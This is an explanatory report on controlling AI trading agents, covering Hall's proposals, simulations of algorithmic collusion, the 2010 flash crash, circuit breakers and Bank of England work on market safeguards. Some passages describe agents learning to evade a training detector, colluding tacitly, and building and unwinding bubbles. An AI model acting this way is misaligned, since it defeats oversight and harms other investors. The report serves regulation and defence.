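Hall's (2024) speech *Monsters in the deep?* discussed how firms might control "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out trading strategies by themselves. Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, but he spoke in a personal capacity. He described a possible future and did not claim that such agents were already in the market.

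One of his concerns was an algorithm that profits by predicting other traders' orders. It might learn that unstable markets are especially profitable and start to make price shocks worse. This tendency could remain hidden on ordinary days, so a firm that tested the algorithm only on those days would approve it.

Hall therefore proposed testing these agents in simulated markets alongside other learning agents, and searching for scenarios that make them behave badly. Neural networks can react sharply to tiny changes in their inputs, so an agent that behaves well in one scenario may behave badly in a very similar one. He also wanted strict risk and loss limits, constant monitoring by managers, and a kill switch.

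Hall suggested including the regulators' rule book in training, following a 2022 technique from Anthropic that teaches a neural network to follow a written "constitution". Regulators or trading venues could require firms to use their rules this way, though he was not sure this was necessary, because managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do. Firms would also have to repeat the training, since a network can lose what it has learned when it adapts to new data.

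This proposal suits language models better than other trading systems because they can read a rule and compare a planned trade with it. A network that only turns market data into orders cannot read the rule, so someone would first have to translate it into a penalty, a limit or a filter. That translation is hardest for rules that depend on a trader's intent.

Hall thought the mixed arrangement from the opening section, in which an AI model supplies only the signal, might be less dangerous. He understood that some firms already used it.

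He also wanted firms to check whether an agent had learned to comply with the rules or only to avoid getting caught. A firm could do this with a second detector that it never uses in training. Suppose the training detector flags 0.1% of the agent's sessions, while an equally strict second detector flags 5%. The agent has probably learned to avoid whatever the training detector measures. The firm could add the second detector to the training, but it would then need a third for the next test.

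## Trading algorithms that learn to collude

The learning algorithms in the last section each manipulated the market alone. Several algorithms can also raise their profits together by competing less aggressively. Economists call this tacit collusion when competitors do it without an agreement, each responding only to what happens in the market. A search for spoofing won't detect it, because the firms want all their orders to execute.

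### Two dealers and a 3-tick spread

Suppose two dealers quote prices for the same share, and customers buy one unit and sell one unit each round. A tick is the smallest price step the venue allows. If both dealers quote a spread of 3 ticks, they share the business and earn 1.5 ticks each. A dealer that undercuts to 2 ticks takes all the business and earns 2, but only once, because the other dealer retaliates by quoting 1 tick. Both then stay at 1 tick and earn 0.5 each.

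Undercutting therefore gains 0.5 now and costs 1 in every later round. Let δ be the value to a dealer of a profit in the next round, relative to the same profit now. Keeping to 3 ticks pays when

1.5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 2 + 0.5δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. If the retaliation lasts only one round, the threshold rises to 1/2.

Fast trading makes this condition easy to meet. Interest hardly matters over a few seconds, so δ is mostly the chance that the same dealers will face each other again under the same conditions in the next round. If those conditions change at random, on average once a minute, δ is about 0.98 with one round per second. With one round per minute it is about 0.37, which is barely enough, and with one every two minutes it is about 0.14, so both dealers would undercut.

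Noise makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the dealers can't see each other's quotes, and each retaliates permanently after its first bad round. Undercutting causes the other dealer a bad round with probability *d*, and bad luck alone causes one with probability *f*. If average profits stay the same, keeping to 3 ticks is more profitable than undercutting when δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 2*d* − 3*f*). With *d* at 60% and *f* at 30%, the threshold is 0.77. With *d* at 50% and *f* at 40%, it is 1.25, which no dealer can reach, however patient. Speed can make collusion harder to sustain, because a shorter round contains fewer trades and so gives weaker evidence of undercutting.

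Adding dealers also raises the threshold, to 0.78 with five and 0.89 with ten, because each dealer's share of the 3 ticks shrinks and the gain from undercutting grows. In an anonymous order book, dealers can't tell who placed a 2-tick quote, so they can retaliate only against everyone. A newcomer unaware of the arrangement can therefore start the same price war as a dealer who breaks it deliberately.

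### A market with two informed algorithms

These dealers understand their situation. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether algorithms that understand nothing about their rivals would end up in a similar place. In each period of their simulation, a new asset trades and then expires, like an option in its last hours. The market has four kinds of participant:

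- two AI speculators, which know what the asset will pay and choose how much to buy or sell from 15 possible quantities;
- a noise trader, whose orders are random;
- investors who ignore news and buy more the further the price falls below the asset's long-run average value;
- a market maker, which sees only the total of the speculators' and the noise trader's orders, and sets a price that keeps its own inventory small and its pricing errors low.

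Each speculator's trades move the price and reduce the other's profit. Suppose the asset will pay €12 more than its average value, and each unit they buy raises the price by €1. If they compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises by €8 and each earns 4 × €4 = €16. If they act as a cartel, each buys 3 units, the price rises by €6 and each earns 3 × €6 = €18. If one then buys 4 while the other still buys 3, the first earns €20 and the second €15.

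Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the average profit falls between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of €17.50 is only about 9% above the competitive profit but gives a Δ of 0.75.

Both speculators use Q-learning, the form of reinforcement learning described in the last section. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for every quantity it could trade in every state. A state consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. After each period, the speculator moves its estimate for the quantity it chose in that state 1% of the way towards the profit just earned plus 0.95 times the best estimate for the next state.

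At first the speculators choose quantities at random, and later they almost always choose the quantity with the highest estimate. They exchange no messages and never see each other's orders. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and ended a session only when neither speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row.

The speculators earned more than the competitive profit at every level of noise, but they did so in two different ways:

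| Investors who ignore news | Noise trading | Route to higher profits | Profit per speculator | Who lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many | Low | Retaliation triggered by prices | 54 | Investors who ignore news: 108 |
| Many | High | Shared learning bias | 54 | Investors who ignore news: 88; noise traders: 20 |
| Few | Low or high | Shared learning bias | 0.54 (in one example) | Noise traders: 1.08 |

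### Retaliation triggered by a price

When noise was low and many investors ignored news, Δ averaged about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The speculators would therefore have earned about 49 each under competition, so collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108 that the other investors lost. Informed traders would have gained the rest from uninformed ones even under competition. Collusion also made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

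In this setting, an unusually large price move is a good sign that somebody traded aggressively. To see how the trained speculators would respond, Dou and colleagues pushed the price with an unexpected random order. When the order was 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, nothing changed in the next period. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both speculators traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time. This response was much weaker one period later, and then both returned to restrained trading.

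This resembles the dealers' price war, but neither algorithm reasons about deterring the other. Early in training, aggressive trading has a high estimated value because the rival is trading at random. Once both algorithms trade aggressively, it earns little and the estimate falls. They then learn that restrained trading is profitable after a moderate price move. Restrained trading produces another moderate move, so they keep doing it. After a large move, aggressive trading still has the higher estimate, so both return to it for a while.

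The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment in which the speculators could no longer use the last price. Nothing else about the market changed, and Δ fell to zero.

### A shared learning bias

When noise is high, each speculator can infer little from prices about what the other did, and retaliation disappears. Both still earn more than the competitive profit because they underestimate how profitable aggressive trading is.

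Suppose aggressive trading is really worth 11 and cautious trading 10. If a run of good luck raises an algorithm's estimate for aggressive trading to 14, it keeps trading aggressively, and ordinary results bring the estimate back to 11. If a run of bad luck lowers the estimate to 8, the algorithm switches to cautious trading and rarely collects the results that would correct the error. Aggressive trades involve larger quantities, so luck affects them more, and the algorithm is more likely to abandon them by mistake.

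If only one speculator had this bias, it would earn less than it could, but when both have it, each benefits from the other's caution. To confirm that no retaliation was involved, Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade aggressively for a single period. It earned more, at the other's expense. The other didn't react, and the first went back to trading cautiously, even though this was less profitable.

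More noise therefore weakens retaliation and strengthens the learning bias, so Δ first falls and then rises. Retaliation dominated when the standard deviation of the noise trader's orders was below about 3, and the learning bias dominated when it was above about 20. When few investors ignored news, the bias caused the collusion at any level of noise, because the algorithms could infer too little about a rival's trading from the price.

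### Objections to the simulation

Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if their profits are above the competitive level and each could gain briefly by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning bias may not count as collusion under the stricter definition in earlier research on pricing algorithms. Brown's objection seems fair for the learning bias, where neither algorithm's restraint depends on what the other does, but it is weaker where the threat of retaliation restrains the algorithms as an agreement would.

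The learners are also simple, with a memory of one period and estimates kept in a table. Dou and colleagues report that a longer memory strengthened the retaliation route. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that when Cont and Xiong (2024) trained competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning, a more advanced method that uses neural networks, spreads also settled above the competitive level. But *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the earlier literature, describes it as plausible that more exploration destabilises collusion, so better learners might collude less. This should apply especially to collusion that comes from the learning bias, a mistake that a better learner would correct.

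Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second of a 6.5-hour trading day, that is between three and 8,500 years. Firms avoid this delay by training in simulators, and newer algorithms need fewer periods. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that two pricing algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at the same pace. In 36% of his simulations, the algorithms had learned to retaliate in a way that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. But his algorithms set product prices for customers whose demand had no random element, so they did not face the noise that prevents retaliation in a trading market.

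The two simulated speculators used the same learning rule and trained against each other, whereas real firms train their algorithms separately and may use quite different methods. An algorithm that learned restraint against a copy of itself may meet a rival that retaliates differently or not at all. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a wide range of learning settings, but all were variations on Q-learning. Real trading algorithms may still resemble one another more than their owners intend. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may make the same errors.

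High profits should also attract competitors. When Dou and colleagues increased the number of speculators from two to nine in the low-noise market, Δ declined once there were four or more, and liquidity improved. Collusion that arises from the learning bias looks even more vulnerable to new competitors, because nobody retaliates against a newcomer that trades aggressively. A firm that noticed its own algorithm was too cautious could also profit by trading more aggressively. Collusion therefore seems most likely in markets where only a few firms have the data and speed to compete.

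The largest gap is the lack of direct evidence from live markets. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation at the European Central Bank's annual forum, said that limited data hinder empirical analysis and recommended experiments with algorithms instead. A researcher would need to know which orders came from learning algorithms and what profits would have been under competition, and public data contain neither. The simulations show that collusion can arise without anyone intending it, but they can't show how common it is in live markets.

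### Simulations in 2026

Two newer simulations suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the type of algorithm and the market. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe experiments from their working paper *Ex Machina*, which the European Central Bank published in May 2026. AI investors chose between withdrawing their money from a fund for a small but certain return and staying, which risked losing everything if the fund failed.

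All the Q-learning investors withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Each failure during training lowered the estimated value of staying, until the algorithms stopped trying it. This resembles the bias against aggressive trading, but it reduces profits instead of raising them. Anand and colleagues call their result "intrinsically different" from collusion because every investor ended up worse off. A shared learning bias is therefore profitable only where less competition benefits every algorithm that has it, and should not be mistaken for an ability to cooperate.

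Anand and colleagues also tested language models, which never withdrew when the fund was strong. When the fund was in middling condition, identical models given the same instructions formed different expectations about one another and made different choices. Results about Q-learning therefore may not apply to trading agents built on language models.

In the other simulation, a follow-up by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, the speculators plan several steps ahead. They learn to buy aggressively together, which draws in investors who chase rising prices, and then to sell together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes this as a bubble that the speculators build and then unwind for profit. Here the speculators trade more than usual, so a firm's exposure limit might restrain them, but only if the bubble requires a position larger than the firm normally allows.

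### Why limits and surveillance miss restrained trading

In the €12 example, the colluding speculators buy 3 units each instead of 4, which puts them further from every pre-trade limit. A dealer that quotes 3 ticks instead of 1 is equally unlikely to hit a price collar. The staff monitoring live trading see small orders and steady profits, so they have no reason to use the kill switch.

Surveillance staff usually search one firm's records for a suspicious pattern. Here, each firm's records show a cautious trader, and caution has many innocent explanations. A dealer may quote a 3-tick spread because the share is volatile or because the dealer has little capital to lose. Before calling the spread too wide, a supervisor would have to work out the competitive spread. Dou and colleagues could calculate it because they had designed the market.

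A regulator that has data on every firm's orders could look for retaliation, in which several firms start trading aggressively right after an unusual price move and later stop together. But firms also do this when they all react to the same news. The learning bias would be even harder to find because it involves no retaliation.

### The search for an agreement

In competition law, an agreement is usually what distinguishes collusion from independent decisions. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to collusion in both financial and goods markets. According to Dou and colleagues, enforcement focuses on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, which leaves collusion by independent algorithms largely unaddressed. EU law also covers a "concerted practice", which is looser than an agreement but still requires some coordination between firms.

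Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* separates three situations. Two are within reach of existing law:

- **People agree and algorithms carry it out.** Two sellers of posters on Amazon's UK marketplace agreed not to undercut each other and programmed their software accordingly. When the software failed, their employees complained to each other by e-mail, which left evidence of the agreement.
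- **Competitors rely on a common algorithm.** In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Lithuanian travel agencies could be liable if they knew of and accepted an automatic cap on discounts in their shared booking system, according to Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*.
- **Independent algorithms learn to coordinate.** Nobody instructs them to, and there may be no contact between the firms at all.

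Lawyers often say that a firm can't escape liability by blaming its algorithm. In *Agentic AI*, Prompers, Ford and Plötz expect regulators to ask whether a business could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. This determines who is responsible for what an algorithm does, but not whether the algorithm did anything unlawful. According to the law firm Axinn, panellists at a US antitrust conference in 2026 proposed a similar test, under which an exchange of information that would be illegal between people remains illegal through an algorithm. But the two speculators exchange information only through the public market price.

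A law against the outcome itself would be hard to write. It would have to specify how aggressively firms should trade on their own information, and a firm that trades cautiously to avoid risk would look guilty. The gap existed before AI, since people who match each other's prices without contact can be equally hard to prosecute. It mattered less when people usually needed to talk to collude successfully. If algorithms don't need to, regulators who look for conversations will miss more of the harm.

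### What might reduce it

Prompers and colleagues recommend building competition rules into AI systems from the start, along with audits and human oversight. These measures should catch a firm that rewards its algorithm for matching rivals' prices or shares training data with them. They are much less likely to detect the behaviour in Dou and colleagues' simulation, because each speculator's only goal was its own profit, and an auditor who examined one speculator alone would find nothing wrong with that.

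Software could also look for early signs of collusion. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021), in *Winning at Any Cost*, trained three agents to play a version of rock paper scissors and found that their choices passed through distinct stages, which a warning system might recognise. A market has far more possible actions and noise, so this is only a starting point.

Removing the last price from the information available to the algorithms ended collusion in the low-noise market, but few firms could trade usefully without recent prices. Hiding prices or delaying their publication would make retaliation harder, but it would also make it harder for other traders to tell what a share is worth. Either measure could strengthen the learning bias if it made the algorithms' results noisier.

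More competition looks like the safest remedy because it weakens both routes to collusion and helps other traders even if no algorithm is colluding. A regulator or venue could encourage it by making market data and fast connections cheaper for new firms. This would help less in markets too small to support more than two or three dealers.

Regulators could also test algorithms together. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Jonathan Hall, whose proposals for simulated markets appear in the last section, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude. A joint test could use Dou and colleagues' method of disturbing the price and watching whether the algorithms retaliate. It could also force one algorithm to trade aggressively for a while. If that algorithm earns more and then returns to its old behaviour,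 it probably learned its caution by mistake. Firms would not want to show their algorithms to competitors, so a regulator or venue would have to run the test, and repeat it whenever a firm retrained its algorithm.

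## Stopping a whole market: from the 2010 flash crash to AI agents

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, many US trading programs sold or stopped buying at the same time, and share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. US regulators and exchanges responded with rules that pause trading for everyone. The Bank of England is now asking whether markets need a similar safeguard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out sequences of actions on their own.

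### A program that followed volume and ignored price

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Traders were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2:32 pm the asset manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) to hedge shares it held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*.

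WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders buy those contracts and pass them back and forth, volume might rise to 60,000. The algorithm would then sell 5,400, even if the price were falling and no new investor wanted to own them. The whole sale took about 20 minutes, while the firm's earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

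High-frequency firms were among the first buyers, but they keep their positions small, so they soon began to sell. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 pm, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Other buyers had largely withdrawn. The remaining E-Mini buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes from 2:41 pm.

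### Five seconds without trades

At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Waddell & Reed's algorithm kept selling throughout the recovery. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 afterwards, at a faster rate, so the recovery did not depend on finding and stopping the large seller. The five-second pause was too short for a person to investigate, but it gave programs and alert traders time to enter buy orders at prices that looked cheap. They might have done so without a pause, but one episode is not enough evidence to tell.

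The pause covered futures only. Many firms that traded shares had limits that stopped their own systems when prices moved too fast. Each stop made sense for the firm, but together they emptied the order books. Some market orders then reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as one cent that market makers posted to meet their duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled them.

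### The dispute over causes

The CFTC and SEC concluded that Waddell & Reed's sale started the chain of events. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the sale was only about 1.3% of that day's E-Mini trading and that more than half of it took place while prices were rising. Both points are correct, but the first compares the sale with a whole day's trading. The algorithm sold 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion, before the pause, and by then hardly any buy orders were left to absorb them.

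High-frequency firms have also been suspected of causing the crash. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records that identified each account in the E-Mini market and found that these firms traded on 6 May much as they had on the previous days and did not cause the crash. But trading as usual meant selling quickly into a falling market once they had bought the small amount they were willing to hold.

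A third explanation appeared in 2015, when US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from home in London, of spoofing the E-Mini market for years, including on 6 May. He pleaded guilty the following year. The CFTC said his large sell orders had contributed to the imbalance in the order book. However, he switched off his program at about 2:40 pm, before the steepest fall, and he had used it on many other days without a crash.

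These explanations are compatible, since a manipulator can weaken a market that a large sale then overwhelms. None involves a malfunction like Knight Capital's. The selling algorithm followed its user's instructions, so a kill switch designed to catch faults would not have stopped it. A price limit in the algorithm would have helped, as would a schedule based on usual volume, like the one that slowed Citigroup's sale in 2022.

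### Bands for one share, halts for the whole market

The US has had market-wide halts since the crash of October 1987, but they were not triggered on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point, short of the 10% threshold for the first halt. After 2:30 pm, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

From June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in a large company's share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. This allowed the bad trade to happen first, and a single typing error could set off a pause. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, known as limit up-limit down. For most of the day, the bands for a large company's share work like this:

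1. A central system averages the share's price over the last five minutes. Suppose the average is $10.
2. It sets bands 5% either side, at $9.50 and $10.50, and no venue may execute a trade outside them.
3. If the best selling price drops to $9.50 and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every venue.
4. The share reopens with an auction, like the one at the close of the day.

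Smaller companies have wider bands. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010, because no venue could have executed them.

The exchanges also lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts and based them on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
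| 20% | No more trading that day |

The new market-wide thresholds stopped trading for the first time in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index fell by 7% on four days, on three of them within six minutes of the opening. Trading resumed each time without the wild prices of 2010, but on one of those days, 16 March, the index still closed 12% down. A halt can give buyers time to return, as it did in 2010, but it can't change the bad news that led investors to sell.

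### Too many separate halts

The bands for single shares did less well on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after falls in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, mostly funds. The S&P 500 was never down much more than 5%, so there was no market-wide halt, but some funds that held the same companies' shares briefly fell by a quarter or more.

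A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because market makers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts, by value, of 100 stocks. Trading in 30 of them is paused, and each of those might reopen at its last price or 10% lower. The fund's value is then uncertain by 3%. A market maker that usually earns a few hundredths of a percent on a trade will quote a much wider spread or stop quoting.

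Hedging also became harder. A market maker that bought an underpriced fund couldn't sell the fund's underlying shares if they were paused, and if the fund itself was paused, it couldn't sell the fund either. The pauses could also delay a recovery. If a fund worth $95 reopened at $70 with bands of 10%, it could rise only to $77 before risking another pause.

Each pause followed the rule, but the rule applied to each security separately, even though their prices depend on one another. US exchanges have since changed their reopening auctions to extend a pause if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance. This makes a reopening at $70 less likely but leaves market makers without a price for longer.

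### Selling before the halt

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts, and this selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6%, and a fund that must sell today estimates a 30% chance of a halt in the next few minutes. If it still holds its shares when trading stops, it expects to get 4% less for them at the reopening. Waiting therefore costs 1.2% on average, while selling at once costs perhaps 0.5% by pushing down the price. The fund sells, which moves the index closer to the 7% halt threshold and gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell.

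Subrahmanyam (1994) made this argument with a theoretical model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, a halt rule lowers prices, increases volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. On 4 January the market fell 5%, paused, and fell the remaining two points within about seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January the fall from 5% to 7% took about two minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Sellers had very little time after the first halt because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US. But investors also had other reasons to sell,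 including a weakening currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the halts probably don't explain the whole fall.

US evidence is mixed. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) used Nasdaq order data to study pauses in single shares and found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards, so the market did not cool off. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms reviewed the market-wide halts of March 2020 and found little sign of a magnet effect. However, its members had designed or operated the rules, and the sample was only four days, three of which had hardly any trading before the halt.

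The magnet effect could be stronger among AI agents than among people. An agent that trains in a market that halts after a 7% fall may learn to sell after a 6% fall without anyone telling it about the rule, and it can act on this within milliseconds. Regulators could make the trigger less predictable, but traders would then find it harder to plan their hedges.

### The Bank of England's question

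Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June 2026 whether the whole market needs a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, to restrict or halt trading when "faulty AI models" set off a crash. Her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), presented this as a subject for research and proposed no rule.

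Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, and that regulators might need more sophisticated ways to hold firms accountable. She was talking about payments as well as trading. In high-frequency trading, orders already go out without a person approving each one. Agents would also take over decisions that people still make, such as which strategy to use and when to abandon it.

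In April, the Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk, but that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly" (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The committee had accused the Bank of a wait-and-see approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden rejected the criticism and listed work on scenarios and simulations, which the Bank will use in its broader stress testing, but the letter does not commit the Bank to a separate test of AI in markets.

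According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), trading firms use AI systems with more autonomy mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, partly because they find it hard to predict what the systems will do and to keep them within bounds. Firms may rely on these systems more directly if they begin to outperform traditional models in tests. The Bank asks whether regulators would then have the visibility, indicators and means of intervention to contain the systems' collective behaviour.

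A joint survey by the Bank and the FCA, published in October, gives a rough idea of how far firms have gone. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports these shares of the firms that completed the full survey:

| Kind of AI agent in use | Share of firms |
| --- | --- |
| Supports decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acts within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Has conditional autonomy | 22% |
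| Has broad autonomy | 2% |

Only 105 firms completed the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so the last row represents about two firms. The results describe only the firms that took part and cover all kinds of financial business, so they can't show how many agents trade.

By November the tone was more worried. Jonathan Hall gave the speech *Principals and Agents* on 11 November, according to the Bank of England's *Speeches* feed. The next day, Jakubowski reported Hall's warning that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

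### Herding by models that work correctly

Herding means many traders make the same trade at the same time, because they share information or methods or copy one another. Suppose each of 100 portfolio managers uses its own model, and each model has a 10% chance of misreading a certain headline and selling €100 million of shares. If the mistakes are independent, total sales average €1 billion and almost never exceed €2 billion. If all 100 managers use the same model and get the same answer, there is a 90% chance of no sales and a 10% chance of €10 billion in sales.

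The average is €1 billion in both cases. A manager that tests its model will find a 10% error rate either way, and its own controls will record a single sale of €100 million. Only somebody who knows which models the other 99 managers use could recognise the danger.

Agents can herd without making a mistake. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents could put markets under pressure even if each one pursues its intended objectives. A switch that acts only on "faulty" models, in Breeden's phrase, would not respond in that case, and the selling algorithm of 2010 was not faulty either.

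The Bank's July report includes an example of how much the pace of selling matters, though it did not involve AI. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as many UK government bonds as pension funds and insurers had sold in the autumn 2022 crisis before the Bank stepped in. The hedge funds spread their sales over a month, and the market coped. The 2022 sales were concentrated in one week, at roughly twice the weekly pace of 2026, and overwhelmed buyers. The two groups sold different bonds in different conditions, so speed is not the only explanation. But AI agents that react to the same signal could compress a month of selling into a much shorter time.

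### Simulating herds

The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank to study herding. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will compare how the two kinds of manager interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints. They want to know which conditions make the language models' decisions more alike.

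The project also aims to examine whether the agents amplify stress and to explore interventions, according to the summary in the BIS's *Project Logos*. The BIS launched the project on 4 June 2026 and lists it as ongoing. Its published descriptions contain no results.

Language models could plausibly herd, but will not necessarily do so. In the fund experiments in the last section, identical models given the same instructions sometimes made different choices. The simulation could test whether they still do so when prices fall quickly and every agent sees the same losses. Its results will apply less to high-frequency trading, because portfolio managers decide what to own over longer periods and other programs send the orders.

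In both her letter and her speech, Breeden suggested using the simulations to explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals. A reinforcement learning agent with such an objective would receive less reward when its selling adds to a crash. If selling immediately would save a firm €1 million but the agent counts the damage to the market as €1.2 million, it would wait. But if every rival's agent sells anyway, the price falls and the firm loses the €1 million without having prevented the crash. No firm would want to adopt such an objective alone, so regulators would have to require it of everyone and check that firms kept it after retraining.

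### Whom to stop, and on what evidence

A conventional circuit breaker responds only to price, but a switch for AI systems would also have to identify them, and order records don't do this reliably. EU firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but in the mixed arrangement the AI supplies only the signal and a conventional algorithm places the order. If five firms rely on the same language model, their orders appear to come from five unrelated algorithms. A regulator would need an up-to-date register of which models influence which algorithms.

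It could instead ask the model's provider to cut off access. This would be quick, but it would also disable everything else the firms use the model for. The Bank says trading firms use autonomous AI for surveillance, so cutting off the model during a crash could shut down some of that surveillance. The cutoff would also leave the conventional algorithms running without new signals, unless the firms had programmed them to stop when a signal goes missing.

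Using the switch would then require evidence that AI is causing the fall. Suppose a regulator watches 20 firms that use AI and raises an alarm whenever at least 18 are net sellers in the same minute. If each firm were equally likely to buy or sell, independently of the others, the alarm would go off by chance about once in 13 trading days of six and a half hours. If bad news gave each firm a 90% chance of selling, still independently, the alarm would go off in 68% of the affected minutes. The alarm would therefore detect herding, but it would also go off during many sensible reactions to news.

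Tests before a crisis would provide better evidence. A regulator could give the models on its register the same headlines, including false or ambiguous ones, and record which models react alike. During a crash, it could check whether those models were selling. The tests would go out of date whenever a firm changed its model or the instructions it gives the model.

Somebody also needs the authority to act. In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that if the Bank spotted a concern about AI in markets, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators, according to Les Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That approach suits a risk that builds up over months, but a crash like the one in 2010 would be over before the Bank could consult anyone. The switch would therefore need an automatic trigger or an official with permission to use it without consulting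 others.

### Across venues and borders

In 2010 the pause in Chicago did not cover shares in New York. The price bands now apply on every US venue, which was possible because the SEC oversees them all. In Europe, each exchange generally sets its own halts. A sale can also span many countries, as in 2022, when Citigroup's London desk sold shares in 13.

A UK switch that stopped AI systems only on London venues might move their selling elsewhere. Shares in many large UK companies also trade in New York, and a fund can sell futures on an index without selling any of the shares in it. The traders left in London would see those prices fall and lower their own bids. A joint switch would avoid this but would require several regulators to accept the same evidence within seconds, or to agree on an automatic rule beforehand.

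They are some distance from that. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called in November for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing AI models before and after release. Sharing test results would be a useful first step, but a much smaller concession than letting a foreign regulator interrupt trading at home.

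### Hedges and missing buyers

AI systems may be buying as well as selling when the switch stops them. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 futures contracts immediately, 300 of them through AI systems, and buyers are willing to take 800, 500 of them through AI market makers. That leaves 200 contracts without buyers. If the switch stops every AI system, 700 contracts remain for sale and buyers want only 300, so the number without buyers doubles to 400.

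This resembles what happened to US shares in 2010, when firms' own systems withdrew and left only the stub quotes. Using a switch to force such a withdrawal could turn a sharp fall into a collapse. Regulators would need to know in advance how much of the buying depends on AI, and that share may change during the day.

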